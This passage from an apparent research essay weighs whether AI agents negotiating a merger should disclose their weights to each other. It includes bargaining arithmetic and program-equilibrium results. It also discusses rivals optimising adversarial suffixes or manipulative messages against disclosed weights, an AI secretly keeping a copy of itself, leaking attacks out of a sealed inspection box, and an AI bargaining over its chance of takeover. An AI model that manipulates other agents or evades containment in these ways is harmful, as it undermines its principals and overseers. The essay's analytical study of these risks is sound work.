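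DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe how disclosure can backfire. In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, which Country 2 can accept or answer with war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 could then make a sneak attack there, whether or not the countries go to war. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess the location, and it doesn't attack because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

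Suppose Country 2 is strong, with an 80% chance of winning the war, and would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Its expected payoff from war is then 0.7 of the territory's value. An inspection would persuade Country 1 to offer 0.7, the least Country 2 would accept, but Country 2 would then suffer the sneak attack as well, so it does better to keep the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers less than 0.7 and the countries fight.

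Conditional disclosure solves this in theory, because Country 2 can reveal its secrets only to a rival that has bound itself not to attack. But DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a rival given an agent's source code may be able to read the agent's private information from it and disclose nothing in return. They suggest keeping private information in a separate module and exposing only the code that determines strategy.

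A separate module could protect a secret such as a lowest acceptable price, but it wouldn't hide the mistakes in the strategy itself.

Two papers come closer to this problem, though neither considers a merger. Lin and colleagues call it a central challenge to get agents that read each other's code to cooperate without exploiting each other. Casper and colleagues present their attacks on football-playing agents as a study of one danger facing agents with open policies.

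Disclosure can also end cooperation even if neither agent exploits the other. Critch and colleagues compare two programs for the prisoner's dilemma. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it is essentially FairBot with a limit on proof length. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD both defect when they can read each other's code and search for long enough proofs, even though their default is to cooperate. This happens because a proof that they defect would make them defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

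These results are hard to guess. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do, and around 95% wrongly expected them to defect. The researchers advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to first stop cooperating by default, and to cooperate only on evidence that the other side will too.

Critch and colleagues call DUPOC unexploitable, but only in the same narrow sense as FairBot. They propose a larger game in which players can also "encroach", which is more harmful than defecting. If a rival encroaches, an agent that falls back on defecting gets −1, when it could have had 0 by encroaching too. A real rival has many more options, including messages that no proof about cooperation covers.

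### How disclosure can cost an agent without an attack

A rival with an agent's weights could manipulate the agent during the talks, for example with a message that makes it accept a bad offer. The rival could also wait and use what it has learned against the agent if the talks fail. If both sides know that the agent would do worse after failed talks, the rival can demand better terms without manipulating the agent.

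The owner can avoid the manipulation by letting someone else negotiate, such as a person or an agent whose weights the rival has never had. The owner's position is still weaker, though, because it depends on what would happen to the disclosed agent after the talks.

*Agenda*, an undated essay on trade between humans and misaligned AIs, gives an example of disclosure changing a bargaining position. An AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and offers to give up the attempt in return for 20% of the resources. Its developers then reveal safeguards it hadn't known about. Its real chance is 5%, so its share shrinks. The developers gain by revealing a strength, but an agent that discloses its weights reveals its weaknesses too.

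The cost can be worked out with some invented numbers. Suppose two agents can share 100 points by merging, and each would get 30 without a deal. Call these 30 points its fallback. A deal adds 40 points to the 60 they would have anyway. If they divide the 40 equally, each ends up with 50. With a fallback of d for the discloser and r for the rival, the discloser gets

d + (100 − d − r)/2 = 50 + (d − r)/2

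Now suppose that only one agent discloses its weights, and that the rival could use them to take 15 points from the discloser if talks fail. The discloser's fallback drops to 15 and the rival's rises to 45. Splitting the remaining 40 points equally gives the discloser 35 and the rival 65, so the discloser loses 15 points even though the rival never attacks.

The discloser loses 15 points under any fixed division of the gains, because the fallbacks still add up to 60 and a deal still adds 40. If the rival could damage the discloser but gained nothing from doing so, the fallbacks would be 15 and 30. With an equal split, the discloser would then get 42.5 and lose half as much.

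Disclosure can still pay if it makes a deal more likely. If the agents would otherwise agree with probability p, a discloser that keeps its weights to itself expects

50p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 20p

If disclosure makes agreement certain, the discloser gets 35, which is better only when p is below 25%. The threshold depends heavily on how much the rival could take:

| Points the rival could take after failed talks | Discloser's share of a certain deal | Disclosure pays if the chance of a deal without it is below |
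|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 5 | 45 | 75% |
| 10 | 40 | 50% |
| 15 | 35 | 25% |
| 20 | 30 | never |

These thresholds assume that disclosure always leads to a deal. When no deal follows, the discloser gets the reduced fallback of 15 points. If disclosure leads to a deal 90% of the time, the discloser expects 33 points, and disclosing is better than staying closed only if the chance of a deal without disclosure was below 15%.

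An agent that is stronger than it looks has more reason to disclose its weights. If its fallback is really 40 and the rival believes it is 30, proving this would raise the agent's share from 50 to 55. But if disclosure also lets the rival take 15 points from the agent after failed talks, the agent's fallback drops to 25, the rival's rises to 45, and the agent gets only 40. Country 2 faced the same problem with its inspectors.

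*Conditional Recall* (2025) links the problem of sharing information to evaluate a deal with what economists call hold-up, in which one party makes an investment it can't recover and the other then demands better terms. Disclosing weights is a clear case because the owner can't take them back.

One remedy is for the rival to promise, before seeing the weights, to divide the gains according to the original fallbacks if the weights confirm the discloser's claims. If the promise is binding, this would restore the discloser's 50 points. It would not protect the discloser if the talks fail anyway.

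### When both agents disclose

If both agents disclose and each could take 15 points from the other, each gains as much as it loses, so their fallbacks stay at 30. A deal gives each agent 50, so both gain if mutual disclosure makes the deal certain, unless they were sure to agree anyway.

The exploitation may be wasteful, though. Suppose each agent could reduce the other's payoff by 15 points but would gain only 5 by doing so. Both fallbacks fall to 20, while a deal still gives each agent 50. If the agents had a 50% chance of agreeing before disclosure, disclosure has to raise that chance above 67% to be worthwhile. It might do so, since both agents now have more to lose from walking away.

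The original problem returns if the agents are not equally good at exploiting each other. If the rival could take 15 points from the discloser, and the discloser only 5 in return, the fallbacks are 20 and 40. The discloser then gets 40 and the rival 60, although both handed over their weights. The swap is worthwhile for the discloser only if the chance of a deal would otherwise have been below 50%. The difference in skill could come from the rival's computing power, its attack methods or the discloser's mistakes. A swap of weights is therefore fair only between agents with about equal skill at exploiting each other, and neither can be sure of this beforehand.

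### What makes the exposure larger or smaller

The number of points a rival could take depends first on how long it has to practice before it next meets the agent. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second could finish one of the main *Claudini* searches in about 17 minutes, so a rival could look for a suffix during a break in the talks. Learning an adversarial policy takes longer. If the work divides evenly, a hundred such chips would take about five hours to train the passing attack on KataGo and about two weeks for the longest attempt against the retrained KataGo. A fast merger therefore protects an agent better against adversarial policies than against suffixes.

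The number of later encounters matters because the rival can reuse any weakness it finds. A weakness worth half a point is barely worth looking for if the agents will meet once, but over 30 meetings it is worth the 15 points in the example. Repeated use also gives the owner more chances to notice the weakness, so the rival's total gain may stop growing once the owner reacts.

An agent is less exposed if it accepts only a narrow range of messages. If its only input is one price from 1 to 1,000, its owner can test every possible offer before sending the weights. Free text allows far too many possible messages to test. The owner would also have to limit the number of rounds, because an attack can be spread over many restricted messages. A Go player never has more than 361 points to choose from, but the ring attack works through a long sequence of individually harmless moves.

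The weights are useful to a rival only while the owner keeps using the policy. An owner that uses the agent only for the merger talks and then retires it would lose little if the talks failed. If the same agent also handles the owner's buying, hiring and computer security, the rival can look for weaknesses in how it does each of these jobs. Disclosing the weights adds less risk when the agent is built on a public model, since the rival could already have practiced against something close to it.

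The agent that discloses first also risks getting nothing back. In the example, a rival that has received the discloser's weights gets 65 points if it keeps its own weights private and 50 if it sends them. If the deal will go ahead either way, the rival has no reason to send them. The agents could give both files to a third party that releases them together, but they need to find one they both trust. Dai saw a similar difficulty for AIs that modify themselves to share a utility function, because no trusted third party remains when only two groups are left.

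A merger ends the exposure only once both original agents have handed everything to their successor and shut down. Until then each is vulnerable, so transferring resources gradually makes the transfer safer but prolongs the danger from disclosure. One agent might also secretly keep a copy of itself and some of its resources. Because it helped build the successor, it could know all of the successor's weights, which would leave the successor exposed to a hidden rival.

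### Inspecting the weights in a sealed box

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what each agent has agreed to disclose and do. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. *Agenda* proposes a similar arrangement, in which each side sends a delegate and the box wipes the delegates' memories after the talks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people can't reliably forget at will. It adds that the same ability to make commitments could enable extortion.

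A box would mainly protect the agent's fallback, because the rival outside never gets a copy of the agent to practice against. Inside the box, the rival's copy would still have the agent's weights and could search for a message that makes the agent's copy agree to bad terms. To guard against this, the two sides would have to limit how much computing the copies can do, which also limits how thoroughly they can inspect each other.

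The result itself reveals some information. *Agenda* points out that the terms of a deal hint at how good each side's alternatives were. The result could also carry an attack out of the box if the attack is short enough. A yes or no and one of 1,000 possible prices carry about 11 bits, while a random 20-token suffix takes about 300, so the result couldn't contain a new suffix. But if the rival's copy could steer the result, those 11 bits could identify one of about 2,000 attacks that the rival had prepared beforehand. Someone also has to build the box, and both sides have to believe that it works.

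### Would a capable negotiator fall for it?

The best evidence of exploitation comes from agents with few ways to protect themselves. KataGo can only play on or resign, which loses the game, whereas a negotiator can walk away and keep its fallback. In the example, this should limit the damage from manipulation to 20 points, the difference between a fair deal and no deal.

The option to leave limits an agent's losses only if the agent knows when to use it. KataGo predicted a win until shortly before it lost the ring of stones, so an option to leave wouldn't have helped it. The language models that GPT-5.2 bargained with were free to refuse a deal, and still lost points on average. A simple program outside the network could reject every offer below the fallback if it could calculate what each offer was worth. That may be easy for a sale, but the value of a merger depends on what the new AI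 will do for years afterward.

A capable negotiator might also notice odd inputs, which should help against strings of gibberish but less against a plausible false notice in ordinary English. If the disclosed network is what checks the inputs, the rival can test each message on its copy and discard those that arouse suspicion. It is harder for the rival to prepare for a separate adviser whose weights it doesn't have. If an attack fools the agent 90% of the time and the adviser misses 20% of those attacks, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, which may not hold, since the ring attack worked on several separately developed Go programs.

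An agent can lose points by being suspicious. If it walks out on 10% of honest rivals, it loses an average of 2 points per negotiation with them, because a deal would have added 20 points. It may also offend rivals who would have offered good terms.

The poker results probably carry over to mergers less well than the Go results. Local best response works because the rules and payoffs of poker are exact, so the attacker can calculate what each bet is worth. A rival rarely knows what the terms of a merger are worth to both sides. Poker and Go are also zero-sum, whereas a rival that wants a merger loses something if it drives the agent away. It therefore has a reason to hold back from exploiting the agent during the talks, but not after they fail.

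Practicing against a large language model is expensive, but a rival bargaining over a large company could afford it. A million practice negotiations, each with ten replies of a thousand tokens, add up to 10^10 tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2 × 10^21 in total. A hundred chips, each running at 10^14 operations a second, would take a little over two days, not counting the attacker's own computation. The attackers in the bargaining experiments needed far less practice than this.

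General ability does not guarantee robustness either, as KataGo's losses showed. The strongest models in *Magentic Marketplace* resisted manipulation better than the weaker ones, but nobody had optimized the manipulative text against their weights.

Zhu and colleagues come close to testing what happens when one negotiator holds another's weights. In one version of their training method, each agent computes gradients through the other agents' policies to learn how changing its proposal would affect whether they commit. Another version uses estimates of those policies. A hostile agent could in principle use the same gradients to find the most one-sided proposal that a fixed opponent would accept. But the agents in the experiment all learn together, and the method aims at agreements that each of them would choose to keep, so the results don't measure what a rival could gain by using the weights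 against an agent that has stopped learning.
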